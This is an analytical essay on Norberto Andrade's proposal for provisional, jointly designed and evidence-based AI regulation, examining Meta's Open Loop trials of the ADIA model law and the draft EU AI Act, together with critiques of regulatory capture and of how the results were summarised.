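# Norberto Andrade's case for experimental, co-regulatory and evidence-based AI regulation

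## Who Norberto Andrade is and what he proposes

Norberto Nuno Gomes de Andrade is a Portuguese legal scholar who worked on privacy and AI policy at Meta. While there, he founded Open Loop, a programme in which companies try out AI rules on their own products and report how the rules worked. He studies how governments should regulate technologies that keep changing, especially AI.

Andrade's proposal has four parts. Lawmakers should treat an AI rule as a best guess that they expect to correct. Companies should apply the rule in trials before and after it becomes law. Government and industry should design it together. Officials should revise it based on its observed effects, which is what "evidence-based regulation" means here.

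His writings do not support all four parts equally. In Meta's *Introducing Open Loop, a global program bridging tech and policy innovation* (2021), the article he signed for the programme's launch, Andrade invites policymakers to test new approaches "before codifying them in law". That covers trials, joint work and the correction of drafts, but not laws that stay provisional after a parliament passes them. He takes up that idea in his work on experimental governance, which means setting provisional goals and rules and revising them with experience. He wrote two reports on it with seven other people. *Towards an Experimental Governance Framework for Emerging Technologies* (de Andrade, Anttila and colleagues, 2022) looks back at earlier experiments, and a second instalment under the same title (de Andrade, Anttila and colleagues, 2023) covers current ones. Both start from the question of how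 to make experimentation the normal way of building technology policy.

### Career

Andrade was legal policy and international relations manager at ANACOM, the Portuguese communications regulator, according to the OECD's profile, *Norberto Andrade*. IE Law School's profile, *Norberto Nuno Gomes de Andrade*, lists his later employers: the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, from 2010 to 2013; Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, in 2014 and 2015; the business software company Workday until 2016; and Meta from 2016 to 2023.

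IE lists him as Meta's Director of AI Policy for all seven of his years there, but he probably didn't hold that title throughout, since he signed the January 2021 launch article as Global Policy Lead for Digital and AI Ethics. IE also says that at Meta he "played a key role in shaping regulatory strategies" on the EU's AI law, among others. This is more relevant to his argument, because it means that the founder of the programme that later gathered evidence about that law had also worked on the company's strategy for it.

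IE's profile of Andrade says he led Open Loop from 2020 to 2024 and dates his consultancy, POLIPRO.AI, from 2021, although he left Meta in 2023. The profile does not explain either overlap. The consultancy advises governments and technology companies on AI policy. Andrade also directs IE's executive programmes on AI law in Madrid and is a senior fellow of the Datasphere Initiative, an organisation that promotes regulatory sandboxes for data and AI. By February 2026 he was also senior adviser on AI policy to the Digital Currencies Governance Group, a trade association for digital-asset companies.

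### One draft rule, handled in four ways

Suppose a ministry wants the makers of recruitment software to assess the risks of their software, such as marking down women or older applicants, before any employer uses it. The ministry has a draft paragraph requiring this but does not know whether the draft is any good.

It could try policy prototyping, which means drafting a rule, or taking an existing draft, and having organisations apply it in a trial to test whether the text is clear, feasible and effective. For example, ten software makers would each carry out the assessment the rule requires on their own product, as though the rule already bound them. They would then report which words confused them, how many hours the work took and whether they found any risk they had missed before.

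A regulatory sandbox is usually a trial of a product. Firms develop or test something under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. For example, a company might bring an unfinished screening tool, assess its risks with the regulator's staff at hand and try it with a single employer for six months. The regulator may also learn that the rule is badly drafted, but that is not the main purpose. Entering a sandbox does not necessarily free a company from the law. At a Paris meeting recorded in Datasphere Initiative's *Advancing global AI governance* (2025), Félicien Vallet of the French data protection authority explained that its sandboxes grant no exemption from the EU's data protection rules.

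Under co-regulation, public law sets the goal and private parties help write or apply the detailed rules. The arrangement is lasting, whether or not it involves a trial. Here parliament would require the assessment, and an industry standards body would decide how to measure bias and how much is too much.

Co-design concerns only the drafting. The ministry would write the paragraph together with software makers, employers, trade unions and perhaps groups representing jobseekers. Parliament would keep the authority to adopt, change or reject it.

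A government can combine these methods, as Open Loop does by mixing prototyping with co-design, but it can also use them separately. The policy scholar Juan David Gutiérrez sorts the world's AI laws and bills into ten approaches and lists "agile and experimentalist" regulation separately from co-regulation, according to Max Planck Law's *Emerging Global AI Regulation Approaches*, the announcement of an October 2026 lecture. A ministry could test a draft rule without involving companies in writing it, or let companies write the rule and never test it. Andrade's proposal therefore needs an argument for joint design as well as one for trials.

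### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already imposes a duty much like the one in the example. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. It sets duties according to risk. It bans a few uses outright and puts its heaviest duties, including risk management, on systems it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment software. Most other systems carry light duties or none. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) treats this design as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is hard to judge early and hard to change late. The Act also involves a good deal of co-regulation, because it leaves much of the detail to technical standards. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that this reliance on standards may shift regulatory power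 to private actors. The Act matters so much to Andrade's case because Open Loop tested parts of the draft with companies in 2022, while the EU institutions were still negotiating it.

### How Open Loop works and who ran it

Facebook, as Meta was then called, launched Open Loop publicly on 11 January 2021. In the launch article Andrade compares the method to the way engineers build software, with "alpha" phases to try different regulatory routes and "beta" phases to refine them. A programme runs in four steps:

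1. A consortium of companies, policymakers and others creates a policy prototype on a specific topic.
2. Companies apply the prototype to their own products and services, while the organisers ask them how clear, applicable and effective it is.
3. The participants improve the text in the light of the answers.
4. Open Loop sends recommendations to policymakers.

In the first European trial, ten European AI businesses worked with a model law called ADIA (Automated Decision Impact Assessment), which required them to assess the risks of their AI applications. ADIA was based on the impact assessment that EU data protection law already requires for risky uses of personal data. Open Loop gave the companies a playbook for complying. Based on the companies' feedback, Andrade called the results "very promising" in an article that Facebook published on the same day as the trial report.

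*How we work*, a fuller description on Open Loop's website, mentions four steps but lists five: problem analysis, assembling the consortium, designing the prototype, testing, and reporting. Redrafting is no longer a separate step. Open Loop publishes its findings in a report with recommendations, but only the lawmaker or agency responsible for the text can revise it, which matters for the fourth part of Andrade's proposal.

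According to the same page, policymakers vet the outcomes and give strategic guidance, academics bring expertise, civil society groups speak for the people the technology affects, and companies do the testing. Open Loop wants the tests to cover how well participants understand the prototype, whether it meets its goals, what it costs to comply with and enforce, how it affects different groups, and what unintended effects it has. These are sensible questions, but the testers can answer some much better than others. A company that makes recruitment software knows whether a paragraph of the prototype is clear and what it costs to follow. It is less able to tell whether the paragraph protects a rejected applicant, and applicants are not among the testers.

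The company founded the programme, lent it staff and put its name on it. Laura Galindo, an AI policy manager at Meta who also led Open Loop, described it on her Rise of AI speaker page, *Laura Galindo*, as "a global program supported by Meta". The launch article also lists Facebook among the companies that would work with policymakers through the programme, so it was a participant as well as the sponsor. Other organisations joined country by country. The table draws on Open Loop's list of programmes, with some details from the launch article and, for Brazil, from Open Loop's *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*.

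| Place and date | What companies tried out | Partners and observers besides Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, September to November 2020 | ADIA, a model law on risk assessment | None listed; ten companies took part |
| Asia-Pacific, under way by January 2021 | Guidance on explaining AI decisions, taken from Singapore's voluntary framework | Two Singaporean authorities, for media and for data protection |
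| Mexico, from February 2021 | A framework and playbook on transparency | C Minds; Inter-American Development Bank |
| European Union, first part June to July 2022 | The draft AI Act | Two Estonian ministries; Malta Digital Innovation Authority |
| Brazil, September 2022 to April 2023 (with a twin in Uruguay) | A playbook on technologies that help to strip identities from data | Instituto Liberdade Digital; the data protection authority and the national AI strategy's secretariat as observers |
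| India, from January 2023 | A framework for consulting the people whom an AI system affects | ArtEZ University of the Arts; The Dialogue |
| United States, from November 2023 | Voluntary risk management guidance from the federal standards institute, NIST | Accenture |
| United Kingdom, from September 2024 | The competition authority's AI principles | None listed |

Much of this is guidance that companies may follow or ignore. The two European programmes involved binding law, in draft or as a model, as did a second Indian one, where Open Loop set out to test the country's data protection act and its draft rules. Governments' role also varied a lot. Singapore's authorities collaborated on a trial of their own framework, whereas Brazil's observed. The phrase "designed jointly by government and industry" can describe either arrangement, although the amount of joint design differs considerably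 between them.

### What he has said, and with whom

Few statements of the case are Andrade's alone. The fullest is the launch article, though even there he writes as "we", on his employer's website, about its programme. The other is two sentences on the Datasphere Initiative's fellowship page, *Norberto de Andrade*, where he writes of "an untapped potential for policy experimentation" and says he is eager to use sandboxes to test ways of sharing and governing data across borders. The page is undated, but he is described there as Open Loop's global lead with no mention of Meta, which would put it in 2023 or 2024 going by IE's dates.

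The longer texts have several authors. The two reports on experimental governance list eight authors and came from a partnership between Open Loop and Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, so their arguments are the group's rather than his alone. According to Datasphere Initiative's *Experts*, he also contributed to a legal commentary on the AI Act published by Wolters Kluwer.

His public appearances go back to his years at Facebook. The technology conferences Rise of AI and CogX both list him as a speaker and include a biography, but not the text of a talk. On 9 May 2022, he and three colleagues from Open Loop and Demos Helsinki led a 90-minute Open Loop workshop, *Designing & Running Policy Experiments in the field of Emerging Tech*, which offered templates to people who wanted to run their own policy trials. The OECD lists him as a business member of its network of AI experts and as a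 contributor to its AI blog. His name does not appear in the Datasphere Initiative's summary of the February 2025 Paris meeting on sandboxes.

The best-documented event since Andrade left Meta is a roundtable on "decentralised and agentic" AI, held in Brussels on 5 February 2026. Agentic systems carry out tasks with little supervision. The Digital Currencies Governance Group organised the roundtable, and the employers' group of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, hosted it. According to the EESC's *Agenda* (2026), Andrade had five minutes for an opening keynote, moderated both panels and gave the closing remarks. The panels covered innovation and competitiveness, and the challenges ahead for the AI Act. The EESC's account, *Decentralised and Agentic AI*, contains calls for simpler rules, faster deployment and "adaptive governance", some of which sound a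 lot like his own. But it doesn't mention Andrade, and it quotes only Sandra Parthie, the employers' group's president, and Michał Boni, one of its members. The rest is the employers' group's own position.

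## Why he says AI rules should be provisional and jointly designed

The reasons behind Andrade's proposal are mostly in the two reports on experimental governance. De Andrade, Anttila and colleagues (2022), in *Learning From The Past*, make the general case, and de Andrade, Anttila and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting The Present*, use it to judge six current schemes. The group's argument goes roughly like this:

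1. Regulators who act early lack information, and regulators who act late lack control, because businesses and institutions already depend on the technology. This is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980.
2. Innovation is iterative. Developers do not go straight from an idea to a finished product. They keep making choices along the way, and each choice is a chance to steer.
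3. Trials of a technology, or of a rule for it, produce information while there is still time to use it.
4. Joint trials build trust. Officials get to see how developers work, and developers get to see how officials make rules.
5. Experimentation should therefore be a normal part of lawmaking, both before and after a rule takes effect.

The second premise is true, but it is not enough to support the argument. A developer can retrain a recruitment system every month, but if thousands of employers have reorganised their hiring around it, a ministry cannot easily make them give it up. Iteration does not remove this control problem. The group's partial answer is to keep several lines of development going at once, in case one turns out badly.

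There is little evidence for the fourth premise. The group's best example is Rwanda, where the government worked with the American company Zipline from 2016 to deliver blood by drone. Two years later, the aviation authority and its partners devised rules that set safety objectives and let operators choose how to meet them. Deliveries eventually reached 95% of the country. The group credits mutual understanding between regulator and company, but gives no measure of trust before or after. The Rwandan government also wanted the drones to fly, so the two sides had less reason to distrust each other than a regulator and a company that disagree over whether a product should be sold.

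### What earlier experiments got right and wrong

The group sorts the policy experiments governments ran in the past century into three types. Each type has a strength and a failing, and the group proposes a change based on each failing.

| Family | Typical methods | Strength | Failing | Change the group wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental lawmaking | Laws that expire, temporary exemptions, pilots, regulatory sandboxes | Makes rigid rules adaptable | Slow to catch on, and often too late to affect the technology | Anticipate technology instead of trailing it |
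| Experimental policymaking | Randomised trials and other comparisons of people with and without a policy | Sound methods | Rarely gives opposing sides common ground | Include the people affected instead of working from the top down |
| Experimental design | Policy prototyping, prizes for solutions | Opens drafting to more people | Stays in small policy labs, far from the centre of government | Join up experiments across the whole policy process |

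Much depends on what happens when a provisional rule expires, as two cases from lawmaking show. In 2007 the EU capped the price of mobile roaming with a regulation due to expire in June 2010. A 2009 review found that the cap had done too little, so the EU tightened it and extended it to 2012. Further cuts followed, and in 2015 the EU decided to abolish the charges. The group recommends almost exactly this process. In the United States, 36 states adopted "sunset" laws between 1976 and 1982, under which rules lapsed unless legislators renewed them after an evaluation. Critics complained that legislators tended to renew the rules whatever the evaluation found.

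The second report covers current schemes. Malta's sandbox helps start-ups show that their products meet existing standards, but does not test the standards themselves. Colombia's sandbox, for AI projects that use personal data, could at least lead the regulator to recommend changes to the law. Melbourne's testbed, which tries out technologies such as sensors in the city itself, attracted 26 industry partners. The group praises its openness but doubts that testbeds can work beyond a single locality.

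De Andrade and colleagues have higher hopes for policy prototyping, though none of the paper's six cases is an Open Loop trial. One prototyping case is a pilot that the US Food and Drug Administration ran from 2017 to 2022, in which it assessed makers of medical software as well as their products, aiming for lighter rules for makers that proved reliable. The agency learned a good deal about how the companies worked, but found that its legal powers were too narrow to try the approach on a broader range of devices and concluded that it would need new legislation. The other is Singapore's health ministry, which has combined design labs, pilots in public housing and flexible rules to bring robots into long-term care since 2014. De Andrade and colleagues call the results there the most interesting, partly because a new industry grew up. But Singapore, like Rwanda, wanted more of the technology.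 Neither case provides much evidence on whether joint experiments can produce a rule that stops a company from selling something harmful.

### Harms that trials miss

A three-month trial with ten companies can show that a paragraph is confusing, but not the harm that appears only when most employers in a country screen applicants with similar software. A short trial can also miss harms that develop slowly. Ranchordas (2021), in *Experimental Regulations for AI*, points out that direct discrimination by an AI system may bring complaints immediately, while indirect discrimination by a sophisticated one may take much longer to show. She recommends basing the length of an experiment on the product's life cycle.

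Some of the group's own examples show better than its critics do that early trials can miss long-term effects. The group illustrates the Collingridge dilemma with the internet, noting that even 20 years ago governments did not anticipate the disinformation that came with it, and it is hard to imagine an early trial that would have. The group also cites Sure Start, a British programme for young children in disadvantaged areas that began in 1999. Evaluators showed its main health benefits only in 2019, including up to 19% fewer hospital admissions by the time children were 11.

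The group's reply, given in its conclusion, is to keep testing after the law is in force. This can work even when a law covers everyone and leaves no untreated group for comparison. Researchers studying a 1988 Californian tobacco law used synthetic control, a method that combines data from other places to estimate what would have happened in California without the law. They found that by 2000 the law had cut smoking by 26 packs per person. But they had trend data going back to 1970. A ministry that wanted to do the same for recruitment software would have to start recording who was rejected, and why, before its rule took effect.

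However, testing after enactment may give officials information too late for them to act on it. If they learn of a harm only after ten years of monitoring, they face the control problem again, because by then everyone uses the software. For harms that are both slow to appear and hard to reverse, this seems to me a reason to start with a stricter rule, which officials could relax later.

### Legal certainty and equal treatment

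A rule that may change in two years seems to make it hard for people to know what the law requires of them, and one that binds only some companies seems to treat like cases differently. De Andrade and colleagues list these worries among the reasons governments rarely use experimental lawmaking, but do not answer them.

Ranchordas argues that laws can change and still provide legal certainty, as long as they are clear and predictable. An obsolete law can also undermine legal certainty. On equal treatment, she cites Advocate General Maduro, who advised the EU's Court of Justice in the Arcelor Atlantique case. He accepted that a legislative experiment has to leave out some of the people the policy might eventually cover, since otherwise it would not be an experiment. The unequal treatment is lawful if it is temporary and follows objective criteria. Ranchordas adds that the experiment needs clear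 objectives, a representative sample and a reasonable fixed period, and that a statute must authorise any departure from existing rules.

Governments often fail to meet these conditions. In 2019 the French Council of State reviewed France's experimental laws and found that some had unclear or contradictory objectives and others had badly chosen samples. In some cases officials cut experiments short and applied the results generally before anyone had evaluated them. The Council also warned that experiments add compliance rules, so a programme meant to lighten the burden on companies can increase it overall.

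The objection about legal certainty and equality applies to only part of Andrade's proposal. It hardly applies to Open Loop trials, because companies try out a draft without anyone's legal duties changing. It does apply to laws that stay provisional after adoption, and how well those laws can meet it depends on how carefully the legislature writes the experiment.

### Evidence as a reason to wait

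Anyone who wants to postpone a rule on a new technology can always ask for more evidence. Giraudo, Fosch-Villaronga and Malgieri (2024), in *Competing Legal Futures*, describe a related danger in co-regulation. Where rules are vague and depend on companies' goodwill, a company can build its business on a favourable reading of the law and then use litigation to delay enforcement. The longer the uncertainty lasts, the more established the business becomes. They think this happened with personal data and is happening again with AI.

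Several EU industries have also asked for a pause in applying the AI Act, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025). In July 2025, the Commission answered that the legal deadlines stood.

The best reply to this objection is that provisional rules can make governments act sooner. Brennen and Perault (2024), in *Experimenting with experimentation*, argue that American legislators hesitate over technology laws partly because they are unsure of the effects and partly because a mistake may remain law for years. A time limit makes such a mistake less serious. This argument is persuasive for rules that take effect now and are corrected later, but it doesn't apply to rules that must pass a trial before taking effect.

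If the evidence is inconclusive, a rule with a sunset clause still lapses unless legislators act, which suits whoever wanted no rule. De Andrade and colleagues note that American states first adopted such clauses to restrain the growth of government. A legislature could instead keep the rule in force until a review gives grounds for changing it. Both versions are provisional, but the first puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the rule, and the second puts it on those who want to change it.

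### Why involve companies, and how to limit their influence

The strongest reason for joint design is that companies know things regulators don't. Selbst makes this point in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* about rules that require developers to assess the harm their systems may do. Only the developers have the necessary information, so they inevitably have some discretion over the assessment, and profit and the fear of liability give them reasons to misuse that discretion. Selbst therefore expects such rules to be slow to change how companies build their products. He is more hopeful that they will produce records policymakers can learn from, since that doesn't require every company to comply fully.

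This supports asking companies what they know, but not letting them run the inquiry. A company that chooses the question, pays for the test and writes the report can steer the result without falsifying anything, for example by asking what a rule costs but not what it prevents. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve those it is meant to restrain, and routine contact may be another. Giraudo and colleagues argue that the Irish data protection authority grew close to the large technology companies based in Ireland and went easy on them. They cite a count by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, according to which other European authorities had overruled 67% of the Irish authority's decisions in EU cases.

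Andrade and his co-authors acknowledge that public or private elites may shut weaker groups out of an experiment or cherry-pick its results. In the second report they warn against "tokenistic" consultation, in which the organisers have already made up their minds. They propose judging participation by how early and how often people are consulted, how varied the participants are, and whether the discussion changes anything. They also call for clear accountability for experiments, but do not say who should be accountable. They do not apply these warnings to Open Loop. The first report describes it as a collaboration of governments, industry, academia and civil society, and does not mention Meta's role in running it.

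Brennen and Perault offer more specific safeguards. In their model, the government runs the trial for a limited time, and participating companies must provide data on compliance costs and product performance. A committee with varied membership tracks the effects, including those on vulnerable groups, and publishes annual and final reports. Companies would therefore neither set the question nor write the report. Brennen and Perault concede that regular contact may still lead regulators to favour industry over time.

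It would also help to fix the criteria for success before the trial starts, as Ranchordas recommends, because this makes cherry-picking easier to spot. Keeping the evaluator's income independent of the companies would help too. Selbst doubts that outside assessors solve the problem if they depend on the industry for business. Balanced committees are useful, but they only affect who gets heard, and even a perfectly balanced one can be at a disadvantage if one side holds all the data. One example of an effort at balance is the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which elected one co-chair from a civil society organisation and one from a company in November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

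### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU has tried something close to joint design on a large scale. Its AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet those duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

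Eight days after the code came out, Meta declined to sign it. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025; Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). Andrade had left Meta by then, so the refusal doesn't show what he thinks of the code.

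The refusal bears on his argument that working together builds trust, because a process with more than 1,000 participants still failed to win over one of the largest companies concerned. Most of the others did sign. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. The refusal is also weak evidence that industry did not simply dictate the text, since a company may reject a code that already gives it much of what it wanted.

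Providers could also capture a regulator by defining the terms it uses. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, still relies partly on providers' own criteria for what counts as safe. Providers also decide when they have tested enough, and no rule requires them to disclose that this was a decision. She wants a public classification of such choices so that outsiders can at least see and compare them.

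The code tests joint drafting more than experimentation, since the Commission describes consultation and expert work, not a trial in which companies applied the draft. Unlike an Open Loop programme, a voluntary trial that companies can leave if they dislike the questions, the code is backed by law. A provider that refuses the code still has to comply with the Act, and can expect more inspections, as Kroet notes. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

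## What the company trials showed about the EU AI Act

Open Loop held two trials in Europe on how to regulate risky uses of AI. In autumn 2020, companies applied ADIA, a model law that Open Loop had written before the Commission published its draft of the AI Act. In summer 2022, a larger group answered questions about the draft. Andrade co-wrote the reports on both trials.

### The model law and the playbook

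Andrade and Kontschieder (2021), in *AI Impact Assessment*, describe a four-week trial in which ten start-ups each picked one of their own products. Feedzai, for example, chose software that estimates whether someone opening a bank account is committing fraud. In the first week, the companies read ADIA and answered questions about its terms. In the second, they carried out a simplified assessment using only the legal text, and in the third, they commented on the process. In the fourth, they received a playbook with a ten-step method, a list of values that AI may affect, a taxonomy of harms and examples of safeguards. Two companies took part only in the first week, so at most eight contributed results on applying the law.

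ADIA required companies to consider, before deploying a system, how it might affect people's rights and freedoms. If a high risk was likely, the company had to write an assessment covering the system, its data, the risks and the safeguards. If it could not reduce a high risk, it had to consult the regulator. The organisers assessed whether companies understood the text, whether it worked and what it cost.

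The companies said the text was clear, but only half were confident they could comply with it. Some did not know what role they had under it. Allegro.ai, which supplies infrastructure that others use to build AI systems, could not tell whether it counted as a "developer".

The law could work only if companies identified risks, judged how serious they were, chose safeguards and checked whether the safeguards were enough. All the companies in the trials identified risks, and they could generally propose safeguards. But most did not judge how serious the risks were, and they were unsure how to tell whether a safeguard worked. Most also concentrated on functional risks, such as biased data or poor performance, and paid less attention to effects on people and society. Feedzai was an exception, noting that people without bank accounts cannot get credit and so cannot show that they are creditworthy.

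Andrade and Kontschieder call the law on its own "only partly successful" in one chapter and successful overall in the next. The first verdict fits their evidence better.

There is little evidence on how much work an assessment would be for companies. They most often estimated between five and 50 hours, but they had only done a simplified assessment. Andrade and Kontschieder say a comprehensive one can take from three months to over a year. They saw no sign that ADIA would overburden companies, but they didn't show that it wouldn't.

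The trial's best result came from the playbook, which helped several companies find risks they had missed. Evo, which makes pricing software, saw that its product might affect shoppers' freedom of choice. RiAtlas, which monitors patients, realised that insurers might use its results to personalise policies. Before getting the playbook, only 60% of respondents had looked for conflicts between values, and 40% had considered the consequences of their safeguards. The report doesn't give the number of respondents, but unless these percentages were heavily rounded, they fit five companies and not eight.

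All the companies said they would change their assessments after reading the playbook, though another part of the report says "the overwhelming majority" did. No group revisited its assessment without the playbook, so some of the new risks may have come from having an extra week to think. But Evo and RiAtlas traced their new risks to particular values on the list, so the playbook probably helped.

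### Procedure instead of prescription

Andrade and Kontschieder's first recommendation is to "focus on procedure instead of prescription". A prescriptive law lists the sectors or uses that count as high-risk and imposes the same duties on every system listed. Under a procedural law, a company follows a series of steps to assess how risky its system is, and its duties depend on the result. The Commission had favoured a list in its 2020 White Paper on AI. Andrade and Kontschieder argue that a procedure will better reflect the context of each use.

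The trial could not show whether companies miss fewer serious risks with ADIA than with the White Paper's criteria, because no company applied those criteria to its products. The organisers could have given half the companies the criteria and the other half ADIA, then asked outsiders to judge which group had missed more serious risks. The trial does suggest that small companies can follow much of a procedure if they get enough help.

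Some of the results count against the recommendation. A procedural law relies on companies to judge how serious their risks are and to notice harms to society. Most of the companies skipped that judgment, and most overlooked those harms. A law that lists high-risk uses would cover a maker of recruitment software whether or not the company had noticed that its product might exclude older applicants. However, ADIA never explicitly told companies to rate the seriousness of each risk. Andrade and Kontschieder propose adding this instruction, but they don't report testing the amended text, so it is unclear whether the change would have helped.

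The sponsor, Facebook, also came up with the idea for ADIA. In its response to the White Paper, it had suggested ADIA to the Commission as a more flexible alternative to having regulators or auditors check systems before deployment. Facebook then designed the trial with Considerati, a consulting firm. Andrade and Kontschieder disclose all this and say that ADIA is not a legislative proposal. The trial is still an example of the capture problem, because Facebook chose to test only its preferred option, and the resulting report recommended that option over one nobody had tried.

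The EU did not take the advice. The Commission's April 2021 draft listed high-risk uses, and so does the final Act. The Act does leave some room for procedure, since Article 6 allows providers to document why a listed system poses no significant risk.

### Questions about the draft Act

The 2022 trial was much larger. Andrade and Zarra (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, report that 62 people from 53 companies spent three weeks in a closed online forum in June and July. Forty-two of the companies had fewer than 50 employees. Estonian and Maltese authorities were partners in the trial.

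Participants read extracts from the draft, answered multiple-choice and open questions, and discussed invented cases. They did not write the documentation that the draft required or bring a data set up to its standard, so the exercise was closer to a structured consultation than to a trial in which companies apply a rule to their own products.

| Provision in the draft | What participants did | What they answered |
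|---|---|---|
| Roles (Article 3) | Chose their own role and assigned roles in invented cases | 45% of 48 disagreed that users and providers are always clearly distinct |
| Intended purpose (Article 3) | Said whether they could describe their system's purpose | 77% of 48 agreed that they could |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Rated their ability to foresee risks and discussed two cases | Most of 45 would assess risks even without a duty to; a majority were "somewhat confident" of foreseeing risks and misuse |
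| Data quality (Article 10) | Rated whether five requirements were feasible | The 53 respondents found "relevant" and "representative" the most feasible, and "free of errors" and "complete" unfeasible |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Said whether they understood what to write | Half of 40 understood how much detail to give about development |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Rated their ability to make outputs interpretable | Most of 37 were at least somewhat confident |
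| Human oversight (Article 14) | Estimated the skill that an overseer needs | Respondents (36) generally expected average or higher technical skill |

Another activity covered regulatory sandboxes. Overall, Andrade and Zarra conclude that most participants found the provisions clear and feasible and thought they could contribute to trustworthy AI. This is a notably favourable result for a draft law, since the participants were companies it would bind.

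The participants' strongest objection was to the requirement that data be "complete" and "free of errors". They pointed out that real data always contain mistakes. Wayve, a British company, added that data can be complete and representative for one use but unsuitable for another, so a developer would have to start again whenever the context changed.

The questions about roles raised the more difficult problem of how to divide liability among companies that contribute to the same AI system. In one hypothetical case, an online retailer hires a consultancy to build a model for selecting job candidates. The consultancy trains it with a marketing company's data and a "social technology company's" open-source framework, and the model is biased against women. Participants most often held the retailer liable, followed by the consultancy. Some also blamed the data supplier, but few blamed the maker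 of the framework. Several said that liability should depend on the contracts between the companies. Meta had an interest in the answer because it had developed PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework for machine learning.

As in 2020, participants more readily named problems inside a system, such as biased data and declining accuracy, than its possible effects on people, such as exclusion and discrimination. Four of the ten companies in the ADIA trial also took part in this one, so the two results are not entirely independent. But the finding is still one of the more believable in either report, because 49 companies were new and the result is unflattering to industry and doesn't help the case for self-assessment.

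### How much the answers can show

Andrade and Zarra wanted to find out whether the draft was understandable, feasible and effective. The companies' answers are good evidence about clarity, since a paragraph that confuses its intended readers is unclear. They are weaker evidence about feasibility, because a company that has never tried to meet a requirement can only guess whether it could. They provide almost no evidence about effectiveness, because nobody measured whether the draft made any system safer or fairer.

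Andrade and Zarra acknowledge that companies facing regulation may give biased answers and may misjudge their own ability to comply. They also warn that results from start-ups may not hold for medium and large companies. In an endnote, they add that they did not check whether participants had chosen their correct role. This limits what the answers on roles can show, since a participant can find a definition clear and still misapply it.

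The participants were also volunteers, and most joined after a personal invitation. They could attend talks with Meta's AI teams, and selected companies that went on to the second phase received advertising credits on Meta's platforms. These benefits were probably too small to change anyone's opinion, but they may have attracted companies that already viewed Meta favourably.

Some participants had a commercial interest in stricter rules rather than weaker ones. The report lists five as sellers of "AI governance solutions", companies that may gain customers when the law demands more. One of them, Credo AI, asked for much more specific rules on which risks to assess. *Policy Prototyping & Regulatory Sandboxes* (Fuelle, 2023), Credo AI's account of its part in the programme, also calls for targeted compliance checks and ends by inviting readers to book a call about the company's software. The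 company's argument about vague wording may still be right. But it matters how many of the participants asking for more guidance also sell it, and Andrade and Zarra do not separate those companies' answers from the others'.

Some of the conclusions go beyond what participants said. Participants found the list of documents long and wanted clearer instructions on how to fill it in. Andrade and Zarra tentatively conclude from this that the draft was too prescriptive, because each detailed requirement raises further questions. They may be right, but participants did not try a less detailed version, and many of their complaints were about vagueness. The case for less prescription in the ADIA trial report also lacks a comparison with the alternatives.

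### The shorter version

In March 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, Meta published Andrade and Zarra's short article about the trial, *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative*. The article gave six recommendations, down from nine in the full report. It said that "European businesses identified" them, although in the report Andrade and Zarra had presented the recommendations as their own, writing that "we tentatively formulate" them.

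The article leaves out the main result, that most participants found the provisions they read clear and feasible, and reports only the changes they wanted. It also omits the stated limits of the research and the finding that companies paid too little attention to harm to people.

The article also omits a recommendation about enforcement. Participants had doubted that regulators could do anything with the technical documentation without many more staff, so the full report recommends enough qualified staff to check it and keep the requirement from becoming a "paper tiger". The article keeps the request for clearer templates, a warning about red tape, and a call for qualified workers to oversee AI systems, which is separate from checking documentation. Together, the cuts make the draft look more burdensome and less popular with participants than it was.

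The account of participants' views on the data rules also changed. During the trial, Open Loop showed participants a wording from the European Parliament that required data to be complete and free of errors only as far as possible. According to the full report, some saw a slight improvement, while others thought the new wording was still too vague. The report's executive summary calls it an improvement without mentioning the division. The later article says participants "encourage" this "best effort" approach. Each version is more definite than the last, although Open Loop had collected no new answers to that question.

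Policymakers are more likely to read this one-page article than the 76-page report it links to. A short article has to leave things out, but a programme meant to supply evidence should take particular care with its summaries.

### What became of the recommendations

Open Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a later summary of the programme, states that many of the programme's key recommendations "were incorporated" in the 2024 Act. It mentions clearer definitions, guidance, duties that vary with risk, and sandboxes. But Open Loop could ask companies about risk levels and sandboxes because the Commission's 2021 draft already had them, so their presence in the final Act is not evidence that the programme influenced it.

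The final text on data quality matches the trial's recommendation. Article 10 now requires data sets to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" and in view of their intended purpose. However, Parliament's wording predates the trial, and Open Loop had borrowed it for the questions. The trial may have strengthened the case for a change already under way, but showing more than that would require evidence such as a negotiator's note or an amendment citing the results.

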